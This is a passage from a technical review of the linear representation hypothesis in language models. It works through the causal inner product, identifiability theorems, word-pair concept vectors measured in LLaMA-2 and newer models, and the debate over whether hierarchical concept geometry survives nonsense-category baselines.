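where *I* is the identity matrix. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The score of concept *i* is *v*ᵢᵀ*M* *u*, so the covariance of two scores is *v*ᵢᵀ*M* Σ *M* *v*ⱼ. By assumption this is zero for any two different concepts, which means that

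*G*ᵀ*M* Σ *M* *G* = *D*⁻¹

for some matrix *D* that has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because *G*ᵀ*M* equals *G*⁻¹, it follows that Σ = *G* *D*⁻¹*G*ᵀ. If *D* is the identity matrix, then Σ = *G* *G*ᵀ = *M*⁻¹, and so *M* = Σ⁻¹. The causal inner product is then the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors.

For the four tokens, the mean vector is (1, 0.5), and the matrices are

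Σ = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and Σ⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]].

Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by the gender vector (1, 0) gives (4, −4), the direction found above from the two requirements. Its dot product with the capitalization vector (1, 1) is 0, so the two concepts are perpendicular under the new inner product. Adding (4, −4) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of *queen* against *king* by 4 and does not change the log-odds of *King* against *king*. Adding (1, 0) instead raises both by 1.

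Equivalently, one can whiten the vectors and then use the ordinary dot product. In this example, one whitening transformation turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* − 2*y*, 2*y*). It moves the tokens to (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the corners of a square. In these coordinates, the concept vector and the steering vector for gender point the same way. Later theoretical work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the causal inner product to treat hidden states and unembedding vectors as members of one space.

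### How much the assumptions matter

The inverse covariance has an advantage that does not depend on any theory of concepts: its results are the same in all equivalent coordinates. If *A* transforms the unembedding vectors, their covariance becomes *A* Σ *A*ᵀ, and the inner product of two transformed concept vectors is

(*A* *v*)ᵀ (*A* Σ *A*ᵀ)⁻¹ (*A* *v′*) = *v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v′*.

A steering vector computed this way has the same effect on the output whichever version of the model one starts with. Weighting tokens by how often they occur in text would also ensure this, but it would give a different covariance matrix and different angles. Only the assumption about uncorrelated scores justifies counting every token once.

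That assumption can easily fail. Adding *bicycle*, at (0, −1), to the four tokens changes the covariance matrix to [[0.56, 0.44], [0.44, 0.56]]. The cosine between gender and capitalization under the inverse of this matrix is 0.33, although the pairs for each concept are as parallel as before. The new steering vector for gender, about (4.67, −3.67), also raises the log-odds of *King* against *king* by 1. One token would hardly matter in a vocabulary of 32,000, but most tokens in a real vocabulary have no gender, and they largely determine the covariance.

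Park and colleagues checked the assumption on LLaMA-2's vocabulary and found that the scores for gender and for English against French were uncorrelated, while the scores for two verb endings were correlated. But they computed the scores from steering vectors that they had obtained with Σ⁻¹. The covariance of two such scores is

(Σ⁻¹*v*)ᵀ Σ (Σ⁻¹*v′*) = *v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v′*,

which is the causal inner product of the two concepts. The check therefore repeats the finding that separable concepts are nearly perpendicular and adds no independent support. That finding is itself open to dispute, because, as Lee and colleagues note, whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular.

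Setting *D* to the identity is a free choice. Making *d* concepts perpendicular to one another imposes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 conditions on *M*, which leaves *d* of its adjustable numbers free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these *d* numbers. The choice affects only the lengths of the vectors for concepts in the basis, but for a concept whose vector mixes several basis vectors, it also affects the angles with other concepts and the direction of the steering vector.

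The need for a basis also limits how many concepts the theory can cover. At most *d* nonzero vectors can be perpendicular to one another in *d* dimensions, whatever the inner product. LLaMA-2, with 4,096 dimensions, therefore cannot represent more than 4,096 independently varying concepts exactly as the theory requires. This limit conflicts with Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that models store more features than they have dimensions. In such a model, a causal inner product could exist only approximately, and steering one concept would always have some effect on others.

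### What models with the same outputs share

Under a mild condition, the changes of coordinates described above are the only changes that leave all probabilities intact. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this with the same cancellation that gives the measurement theorem. Suppose two models with vectors of length *d* assign the same probabilities after every text, and mark the second model's vectors with a prime. Their log-odds must agree, so for any two tokens *y* and *z*,

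(*u′*(*y*) − *u′*(*z*)) · *h′* = (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*)) · *h*.

Suppose *d* pairs of tokens have differences that are linearly independent in both models, and these differences form the columns of two matrices, *L′* and *L*. Then *L′*ᵀ*h′* = *L*ᵀ*h*, so *h′* = (*L′*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ*h*. The matrix in front of *h* is the same for every text, so one model's hidden states are a linear transformation of the other's. Roeder and colleagues call the existence of such pairs the diversity condition. The condition requires at least *d* + 1 tokens, and large vocabularies have many more.

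The two models' unembedding differences are also related by a linear transformation, which keeps parallel vectors parallel. If *queen* minus *king* is parallel to *woman* minus *man* in one model, they are parallel in every model that has the same output probabilities and meets the condition. The output probabilities therefore determine whether two differences are parallel, but not the ordinary angle between two concepts.

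Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks approach this result. They first trained two small networks from different starting points on artificial data that met all the conditions, and the networks' representations became almost exact linear transformations of each other. In a test on images, the match improved with more data and larger networks. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final hidden states matched better across models than those of three earlier layers, as expected from a theorem about the final layer.

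The GPT-2 test was loose because the four models produce different probabilities and have hidden states of different lengths. The similarity measure, SVCCA, also starts by discarding the directions in which the hidden states vary least. Yao and colleagues observe that general linear transformations can change the result of this step, even though SVCCA is meant to ignore such transformations.

Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have vectors of different lengths. In such models, some components of the vectors may never affect the output. If every hidden state has a zero in its third coordinate, the third coordinates of the unembedding vectors can take any values without changing the output. *Queen* minus *king* could then be (1, 0, 5) and *woman* minus *man* (1, 0, −5). These differences have a cosine of −0.92, but the log-odds of the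 two pairs are equal after every text. All equivalent models share parallelism within the subspace that affects the output, but not necessarily outside it.

This does not explain why researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the whole vectors, including any components that have no effect. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or that something in the architecture or training algorithm may keep the irrelevant components small.

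They also proved a result about probes that needs no word pairs. Suppose a text is followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model's hidden state after the question, or at least the part that affects the answer, may be a linear function of its hidden state before the question, plus a constant. If so, a linear probe on the earlier hidden state can predict the odds of *yes* against *no*. Under conditions that again exclude the components without effect, if one model has this linear relation, so does every model with the same output probabilities.

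These theorems do not explain why a property holds. Marconato and colleagues remark that the differences between random strings of characters could be parallel too, so the link with meaning must come from regularities in the text that people write. The theorems also require two models to have the same vocabulary and assign exactly the same probabilities. Two models would both match the true distribution of text, and hence each other, only if they had enough capacity. Even then, they would not match it exactly if some texts have a true probability of zero, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

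### Words and concepts outside the theory

Some obvious pairs cannot be used because each word must be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits *princess* into *prin* and *cess*, which rules out the pair *prince* and *princess*. The French words *bas* and *est* are single tokens, but the same tokens also begin English words such as *basalt* and *estuary*, so their vectors reflect more than the French meaning. Park and colleagues could drop split words from their lists, but they had no remedy for tokens shared between words, and they report that these add a lot of noise.

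Many concepts have no suitable word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give truthfulness as an example. No single token makes the statement "The earth is flat" false. The Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite to pair it with, but Lee and colleagues mention a feature for it that other researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

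A word pair can fit several concepts. Nguyen and Leng point out that *king* and *queen* also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If most of the female words in a list were also longer or rarer than the male ones, the mean difference would include length or rarity, and the theory provides no way to detect this.

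Nguyen and Leng use pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful one, instead of word pairs. They take the difference between the hidden states for each pair, scale these differences to equal length and add them up. This allows for concepts that take a whole sentence to express, and for hidden states from inner layers, which the theorems about the output layer do not cover. But the prompts in a pair must differ only in the intended concept, which is harder to arrange for whole sentences than for single words.

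## Do word pairs share a direction in trained models?

The differences between paired words are unlikely to be exactly parallel in a trained model. Researchers therefore check whether the difference for one pair aligns with those for the concept's other pairs more closely than an arbitrary difference does.

### The measurement in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues ran this test on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 unembedding vectors of 4,096 coordinates each. Their procedure for one concept is:

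1. List word pairs that differ in the concept, and keep those in which both words are single tokens.
2. In each pair, subtract the first word's unembedding vector from the second's.
3. Average the differences over all pairs except one.
4. Divide the average by its length.
5. Project the omitted pair's difference on the result, then repeat with each of the other pairs omitted in turn.

Lengths and projections follow the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues estimate with the inverse covariance of the vocabulary.

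Leaving a pair out of the mean matters most when a concept has few pairs. Suppose a concept has three pairs, with differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 3), and we use the ordinary dot product for simplicity. The mean of the first two differences points along (1, 0), and the projection of the third onto that direction is 1. If the mean had included the third pair, the projection would have been 2.4.

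The test covered 27 concepts and 641 pairs. Some of the lists are very short:

| Concept | Example | Pairs | Source of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun to plural | album, albums | 63 | BATS |
| verb to past form | accept, accepted | 47 | BATS |
| English to French | April, avril | 46 | ChatGPT-4 |
| frequent to infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 | ChatGPT-4 |
| country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 | an online list |
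| thing to part | bus, seats | 13 | BATS |
| male to female | actor, actress | 11 | BATS |
| adjective to *un-* form | able, unable | 5 | BATS |
| pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 | ChatGPT-4 |

Park and colleagues first say that 22 of their 27 concepts come from BATS, the analogy test set. They correct this in an appendix, where they report that ChatGPT-4 generated the word pairs for eight of the concepts. Some of these pairs differ in more than the intended concept. For example, *terrible* is rarer than *bad* but also stronger, so the vector for frequency may include intensity.

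For comparison, Park and colleagues projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs on each concept vector. The real pairs had substantially higher projections for every concept except thing to part, though in the appendix they write more loosely that "some concepts" fail. Part-whole relations also had some of the worst results in the analogy tests on static word vectors. The success with pronouns means only that four pairs had high projections.

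### How parallel the pairs are

Park and colleagues published these results as histograms, without a score for each concept. Their inner product does fix the scale of the plots, however. For a concept vector *v* of length 1, the projection of a random token's vector has variance

*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Σ Σ⁻¹ *v* = *v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v* = 1.

The projection of the difference between two independently drawn tokens therefore has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41, whatever the concept. A word pair with a projection of 10 would be seven standard deviations from the mean for random pairs.

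Such a pair could still point mostly in other directions. Under the same inner product, the squared length of a random difference averages 2 × 4,096 = 8,192, which gives a length of about 90. If the word pair's difference were also that long, its cosine with the concept vector would be only 0.11. A histogram can therefore show a clear gap between real and random pairs even if no two real pairs are close to parallel. The gap shows only that the real pairs share a component, which may be a small part of each difference.

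The gap also doesn't show that it matters which word is paired with which. Shuffling the second words among the pairs leaves the mean difference unchanged, so it would hardly affect the average projection. Shuffled pairs, which Fournier and colleagues used on static word vectors, would be a stricter comparison than random pairs.

Repeated words can also create agreement. The list of things and their colours has 21 pairs, so it very likely uses some colours more than once. If *ant* and *coal* both go with *black*, both differences contain the vector for *black*. If the three words' vectors were equally long, the differences would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the vectors were unrelated. Omitting one pair at a time does not remove this effect, because the other pair with *black* stays in the average.

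### Tokens that are not words

BATS has 50 pairs for each relation, and the single-token rule left 11 for male to female and 5 for the prefix *un-*. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so the LLaMA-2 results are mainly about common words.

Some tokens in the remaining pairs, such as *est*, also begin English words. About 90% of LLaMA-2's two trillion training tokens were English, so the English uses may well dominate the vectors for some of the French words. This probably makes the pairs look less parallel than they would if each word had its own token, so it could help explain weak results without casting doubt on strong ones.

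*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the approach to words of several tokens by keeping all their unembedding vectors, in order. *Princess* becomes two vectors, one for *prin* and one for *cess*. The ordered set is called a frame if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The test used the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 model families and the Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary that groups words from many languages into sets of synonyms. Over 99% of words had linearly independent vectors, although the share was lower for Phi 3 on entries of more than five tokens, which are mostly compounds and expressions.

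That result is weaker than it sounds, because three or four vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent unless a token occurs twice. A second test represented each concept by combining the frames of the words in one set of synonyms. Words had positive projections on their own concept's frame, while random frames had projections near zero. But a word tends to have a positive projection on any average that includes it. The test also didn't subtract one value of a concept from another, so it leaves open whether the change from *prince* to *princess* resembles the change from *king* to *queen*.

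### Angles between concepts

Park and colleagues also computed the causal inner product between each pair of their 27 concept vectors, scaled to length 1, and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most values are close to 0, as the theory requires for causally separable concepts, though random vectors can be nearly perpendicular too. The larger values form blocks among the first ten concepts, which all involve verbs, and among the last four, which are pairs of languages.

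Park and colleagues take the blocks as a sign that the inner product respects meaning, but subtraction alone would produce much of the pattern. The first six concepts are the six possible differences between four verb forms, such as *add*, *adds*, *adding* and *added*. For any verb,

*u*(adds) − *u*(adding) = [*u*(adds) − *u*(add)] − [*u*(adding) − *u*(add)],

and a nonzero difference between two vectors cannot be perpendicular to both of them. Suppose one replaced the four verb forms with four lists of unrelated words whose average vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another. Two differences that shared a list would have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, and two that shared none would have a cosine of 0. The languages follow the same pattern. English to French has a high inner product with French to German and French to Spanish, but almost none with German to Spanish.

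The vector from lowercase to uppercase overlaps noticeably with the vector for every language pair except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues point to spelling rules, since German capitalizes all nouns, English capitalizes only proper nouns, and French and Spanish have conventions similar to each other. Some of the word pairs change capitalization as well as language, such as *ami* to *Freund* and *April* to *avril*. The definition of a word pair allows only one concept to differ, so these pairs should not be on the list.

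Even under the ordinary dot product, most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were surprisingly close to perpendicular. But the frequency vector overlapped strongly with many unrelated concepts, and the English-to-French vector hardly overlapped with the vectors for other language pairs that include French. The causal inner product improved on both results.

In Google's Gemma-2B, the heatmap for the ordinary dot product showed no sensible pattern, while the one for the causal inner product resembled LLaMA-2's. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin of the space may be meaningful in Gemma because the model uses the same matrix for input and output (weight tying). This cannot be the whole explanation, since a concept vector is a difference between unembedding vectors and moving the origin does not change it. To explain the result, weight tying would have to affect how the vectors are spread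 out.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives further evidence against ordinary angles. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few learned features. When the researchers trained one on unembedding vectors without whitening them first, the features had no coherent meaning and were completely different from those learned with whitening.

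But whitening can also remove information. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built vectors for 28 scales such as kind to cruel, using ten pairs of antonyms for each. Unlike Park and colleagues, they scaled every difference to the same length before averaging, which prevents a few long differences from dominating. They then compared the model's token vectors for 301 words with survey ratings of the same words from 1,750 people in the United States. A good kindness vector should have a higher cosine with words that people consider kind. This test is demanding because a direction built from only ten pairs has to order hundreds of words correctly.

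In Google's Gemma-3 models, the correlation between cosines and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. It was somewhat weaker in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Kozlowski and colleagues used the input matrix, which in Gemma-3 is also the output matrix. Whitening reduced the average correlation by about 20%.

Their explanation is that some concepts overlap for good reason. Many pairs of scales had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and the cosines correlated at 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two scales agreed. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind. The two concepts are causally separable, since a thing can be soft and cruel, so under a causal inner product they should be perpendicular. Kozlowski and colleagues regard the overlap as part of what the words mean. The causal inner product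 is meant for changing softness without changing kindness. The other seems better suited to predicting how people judge a word, which requires keeping the association.

### Newer models

Lee and colleagues warn that a result from one model may not hold in another with different training data or a different architecture. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the closest thing to a replication on newer unembedding matrices is *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026). It uses the same 27 concepts, with 4 to 228 pairs each, in four small models, one each from the SmolLM2, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families.

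They measured where concept vectors lie relative to the spread of the vocabulary. They divided each vector into components along the principal axes of the unembedding vectors, ordered from highest variance to lowest. The score is 0 if the vector's squared length is distributed over the axes in proportion to their variance, positive if the high-variance axes have more than that proportion, and negative if the low-variance axes do. Concept vectors averaged about +0.07, and the differences between 1,000 random token pairs averaged about −0.10. The gap was statistically significant in all four models (*p* < 0.0001).

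Averages of word pairs are therefore not just random differences in these models either. The score does not measure whether the individual pairs agree with one another. A random sample of the vocabulary contains many rare tokens and word fragments, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between common whole words and other tokens.

Acharya and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they built vectors for the same concepts from hidden states. The score was negative in all 17 models they tested, averaging −0.28. The theory of the output layer predicts a shift in this direction. In that theory, the steering vector, which belongs to the space of hidden states, is the concept vector multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which divides each component by the variance along its axis. This can turn a vector that lies mainly along high-variance axes into one that lies mainly along low-variance axes. The agreement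 is only rough, because random directions also have negative scores, and the concept vectors' scores were more extreme than those of matched random directions in only 13 of the 17 models.

A second experiment by Acharya and colleagues gave evidence against the causal inner product. They tried to map concept vectors from one language to another by finding the rotation that best matched the two sets, with and without whitening. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening did better than plain rotation 50.3% of the time. When they repeated the test with covariance matrices that kept the real variances but had random axes, the figure was 51.0%. The true axes of the covariance evidently did not help with this task. However, the theory is about next-token probabilities, not translating vectors between languages.

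Other researchers have used the word pairs only on hidden states, so they have not tested the unembedding matrix. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) applied the 27 lists to models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from the hidden states and trained a linear classifier to tell the first words from the second. The classifier's weights aligned much more with the difference vector for the same concept than with those for other concepts. Some alignment was to be expected, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs used to compute the difference vectors. With a few dozen words in thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even arbitrary ones.

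Analogies such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing* also work in hidden states to some extent. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) found that the nearest neighbour was the right answer 47% of the time in LLaMA-2's raw hidden states. Accuracy rose to 80% after they transformed the hidden states with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings between positions in a text. Much of the parallel structure in a hidden state may therefore lie in a subspace, in which case a cosine over all coordinates would understate it.

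### Eight languages

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive study of a single kind of concept, language. The researchers applied the LLaMA-2 procedure to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). These form 28 language pairs, to which they added three other concepts, such as male to female. They took translations from a bilingual lexicon for English, German, French and Spanish and from Google Translate for the rest, again keeping only single tokens. They tested Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

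The 28 pairs are not all independent. If each language had one average vector, all 28 differences would be combinations of seven of them.

As in LLaMA-2, projections of real pairs were mostly positive, while those of random pairs centred on zero. The separation was clean for male to female and partial for most pairs of languages. It was poor for closely related or underrepresented languages, although even Dutch to Swedish did better than chance. Shared spelling could account for some of the poor separation. *Casa* means "house" in both Spanish and Portuguese, and if it is a single token, the difference between the Spanish and Portuguese vectors is exactly zero.

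Most language pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this result by itself, so they base their argument on the overlaps they found. These follow known relationships between languages, which random noise would not explain. One overlap is between German and capitalization, so the overlaps reflect spelling as well as ancestry.

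The four languages of each family formed roughly a tetrahedron, with more closely related languages nearer to one another. Only the distances are informative, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

The overlaps also appeared when Marinov and colleagues applied the vectors to running text. They projected the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages onto each concept vector. Vectors involving French or Spanish separated the two languages clearly, while the male-to-female vector did not. The Italian-to-Portuguese vector separated them to some extent, although it was built from neither language. They infer that a safety filter developed in English might work partly in Spanish and less well in more distant languages, but they did not test any filters. Adding language vectors to hidden states shifted the odds between translated words in the expected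 direction but gave them only limited control over the generated text.

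## Categories and hierarchies, tested against nonsense concepts

Word pairs cannot capture a concept that has no opposite, such as being an animal. To cover such concepts, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the word-pair theory to categories and their subcategories, and tested it on more than 900 concepts. Critics then got very similar pictures from lists of unrelated words. The dispute helps separate the findings that any list of words would produce from those that depend on meaning.

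### A category as a vector with a length

The extended theory starts from features such as "is an animal", which the next word either has or lacks. One feature is subordinate to another if every token that has the first also has the second, so mammal is subordinate to animal. A contrast between words can also be subordinate to a feature. Changing *dog* to *cat* is subordinate to mammal because both words name mammals, but changing *dog* to *eagle* is not.

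In whitened coordinates, a concept vector and its steering vector point the same way. Here *g*(*y*) is the whitened unembedding vector of token *y*, and ℓ(animal) is the vector that makes animals more likely when added to the hidden state. The original theory required that such a vector not affect causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues now require that it not affect subordinate concepts either, because if ℓ(animal) made *dog* more likely relative to *cat*, it would be partly a vector for dogs.

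Under this requirement, adding ℓ(animal) must not change the log-odds of *dog* against *cat*. The change is ℓ(animal) · (*g*(dog) − *g*(cat)), so the two words must have the same dot product with ℓ(animal). The same is true of any two animals, and of any two tokens that are not animals, such as *France* and *sandwich*. Shifting every token vector by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so one can choose a shift that makes the dot product 0 for all non-animals. All animals then have the same positive dot product with ℓ(animal).

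A direction found from word pairs has no natural length, but this shared score supplies one. Park and colleagues choose the length of ℓ(animal) so that

*g*(*y*) · ℓ(animal) / |ℓ(animal)|² = 1 if *y* is an animal, and 0 otherwise.

Real models can satisfy this only approximately. Google's Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors with 2,048 coordinates, so each feature vector would have to meet far more conditions than it has coordinates.

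Once feature vectors have lengths, one can add and subtract them. A concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, becomes a polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of its values. Park and colleagues prove that if the model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four, and so on). If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish instead lay on one line, any step along that line that made fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird.

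### Hierarchy as right angles

The main theorem concerns concepts at different levels of a hierarchy. It has four parts, given here with examples:

- (a) ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal).
- (b) ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal).
- (c) ℓ(animal) − ℓ(plant) is perpendicular to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal).
- (d) ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(dog) − ℓ(mammal).

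Part (a) follows from how the difference ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) scores tokens. All mammals get one score, all other animals get another, and everything else gets 0, so the difference separates mammals from other animals. This contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding ℓ(animal) must not change it. Under the causal inner product, this means that ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) is orthogonal to ℓ(animal). Applying (a) to birds and to mammals and subtracting the two equations gives part (b).

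In three dimensions, the vectors could be (3, 0, 0) for animal, (3, 4, 0) for mammal and (3, 0, 4) for bird. Each child keeps its parent's vector and adds a perpendicular component of its own. The cosine is 0.6 between mammal and animal, and 0.36 between mammal and bird. Siblings have a positive cosine because they share the component for animal, even though nothing is both a mammal and a bird.

This arrangement also affects methods that search for one direction per feature, such as sparse autoencoders. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap too much to separate easily, but the vectors for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal separate cleanly.

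### The measurements on WordNet

The concepts came from WordNet, which records not only synonyms but also which meanings are kinds of which others. Park and colleagues used 593 noun meanings and 364 verb meanings in Gemma-2B, and repeated the noun tests in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each vector as follows:

1. Whiten the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary.
2. Compute the mean *m* and the covariance matrix *C* of the concept's own tokens.
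3. Multiply *m* by the inverse of *C* and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction *d*.
4. Multiply *d* by *d* · *m*, the average score of the concept's tokens along it.

The third step is a form of linear discriminant analysis. It gives less weight to directions in which the members differ, because the theory requires all animals to score the same. Most concepts have far fewer tokens than the space has dimensions, so Park and colleagues used a method for estimating *C* that works with small samples. The plain mean *m* also served as an estimate of the concept vector, but token scores along it varied more.

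The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0 for almost every noun concept, as (a) predicts. Part (d) held about as well, and so did both parts for verbs and in LLaMA-3. The vectors were no longer perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, without whitening.

Park and colleagues also added the vector for a contrast, scaled to length 1, to a hidden state and measured how the output changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all pairs of words from the two categories.

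| Added vector | Change for the same contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the subordinate contrasts hardly changed. But the theory requires that no pair of words change, and the standard deviations are large. For the mammal–reptile pairs, the standard deviation is 1.22 in log-odds, and a change of that size multiplies the odds by 3.4. The differences between random pairs of tokens have a standard deviation of 1.41 along any direction in whitened coordinates, so the mammal–reptile pairs varied almost as much along the added vector as random pairs would. The changes depend only on the unembedding vectors, not on the text the model has read.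 Park and colleagues had also fitted the vectors on all the words, including the ones they measured, which makes some success inevitable.

### The same pictures from meaningless lists

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues (2024) ran the published code on other word lists. One list held emotions, sorted into groups such as joy and sadness. Another had five invented categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words. They also kept the real animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers, as in a model before training.

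Each experiment gave results similar to the original's. Sadness appeared perpendicular to joy, and the invented categories showed the right angles expected of a hierarchy, with vectors that formed neat simplices. The animal categories did the same in the untrained matrix. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the geometry is "trivially true" in spaces with many dimensions and that whitening makes it more so.

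Chance alone accounts for much of this. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. The standard deviation is 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 0.016 for LLaMA-3-8B, which has 4,096. Unrelated vectors in either model would therefore look perpendicular on an ordinary plot.

Whitening has a similar effect on vectors that are not random. It makes the vocabulary's covariance matrix equal to the identity, so the average of (*g*(*y*) · *g*(*y′*))² over all pairs of tokens is exactly *d*, as is the average squared length of a token vector. If all the vectors are equally long, the average squared cosine is *d*/*d*² = 1/*d*, the same as for random directions. No arrangement of that many vectors in *d* dimensions has a lower average. This holds regardless of what the tokens mean or whether the model has been trained.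 When the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make every token exactly perpendicular to every other.

A few hundred animal words could be strongly similar to one another without noticeably changing an average over billions of pairs. We should therefore expect vectors to be nearly perpendicular by default after whitening, including in the heatmaps of the 27 word-pair concepts, and clear similarities need another explanation.

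Simplices are even easier to obtain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Random vectors almost never do either. The theory makes the stronger prediction that each category's tokens cluster at its vertex, but unrelated words can appear to cluster this way too.

### What set inclusion guarantees

A small example accounts for both the clusters and the right angles. Suppose four tokens, *dog*, *sandwich*, *France* and *running*, have unembedding vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. Nothing in this space reflects meaning. Put all four tokens in a nonsense parent category and the first two in a nonsense child category, and represent each category by the mean of its members:

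parent = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and child = (½, ½, 0, 0).

The difference, child − parent, is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). Its dot product with the parent is 0, so part (a) of the theorem holds exactly. The same is true for any two sets of perpendicular tokens when one contains the other. If the child has *n* members and the parent has *N*, their dot product is *n* × (1/*n*) × (1/*N*) = 1/*N*. The parent's squared length is also 1/*N*, so the dot product of the difference with the parent is 1/*N* − 1/*N* = 0.

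The example works only with means of the members' vectors. Golechha and colleagues illustrated the same point with sums, but part (a) fails for sums because the dot product here would be 2 − 4 = −2. Their argument still holds despite this error, because the estimator that Park and colleagues used gives vectors close to the mean.

The scores also match the theory, which requires 1 for members and 0 for non-members. For the child category, *dog* scores ½ divided by the squared length ½, which is 1, and *France* scores 0. *Dog* scores 1 only because it helped form the mean it is measured against. Fitting the child vector on *dog* alone would have given *sandwich* a score of 0.

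Park and colleagues had a control that seemed to rule out chance. They replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine between the "parent" and the difference moved far from 0. In the example, this is also automatic. Take a child and an unrelated category *q* of equal size, with no members in common. Their dot product is 0, so

(child − *q*) · *q* = −|*q*|²,

and the cosine is −1/√2, or −0.71. If *q* has four times as many members as the child, the cosine is −0.45. The control subtracts a vector from something unrelated to it and then finds that the result points partly away from that vector. As Lee and colleagues put it, the contrast with a random parent largely reduces to the observation that a random vector's squared length is not zero. It cannot by itself show that a model learned a hierarchy.

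### Tests that nonsense categories fail

Park, replying to an early version of the critique, agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. A revised version of the study added a shuffled baseline, which keeps every WordNet list and every unembedding vector but assigns the vectors to words at random. The vectors for *mammal* are then a random set, but still a subset of those for *animal*. This is in effect a nonsense hierarchy with the same set sizes and inclusions as the real one, and it is a better control than a random parent.

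When Park and colleagues used all the words, the shuffled hierarchy also had the predicted right angles. They explained this with essentially the calculation above, so the two sides agree on this point.

They then drew 70% of each concept's words at random, independently of the other concepts, and estimated the vectors from these samples. This broke the inclusions, since some words in the mammal sample were now missing from the animal sample. With the real unembedding vectors, the cosine between parent and difference stayed near 0. With the shuffled vectors, it fell to about −0.2, roughly nine standard deviations from the value expected for two random directions.

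Perpendicular token vectors of length 1 give almost the same figure. Suppose a child has 10 words and its parent 20. The samples contain 7 and 14 words, and on average they share 4.9. The dot product of the two means is 4.9/(7 × 14) = 0.050, while the parent's squared length is 1/14 = 0.071. The difference therefore points slightly away from the parent, with a cosine of −0.24. If the parent is three times the size of the child, the cosine is −0.19. So the shuffled vectors behave like unrelated tokens, unlike the real ones. If animal words share a large common component, two samples of them have nearly the same mean even when a few words are missing.

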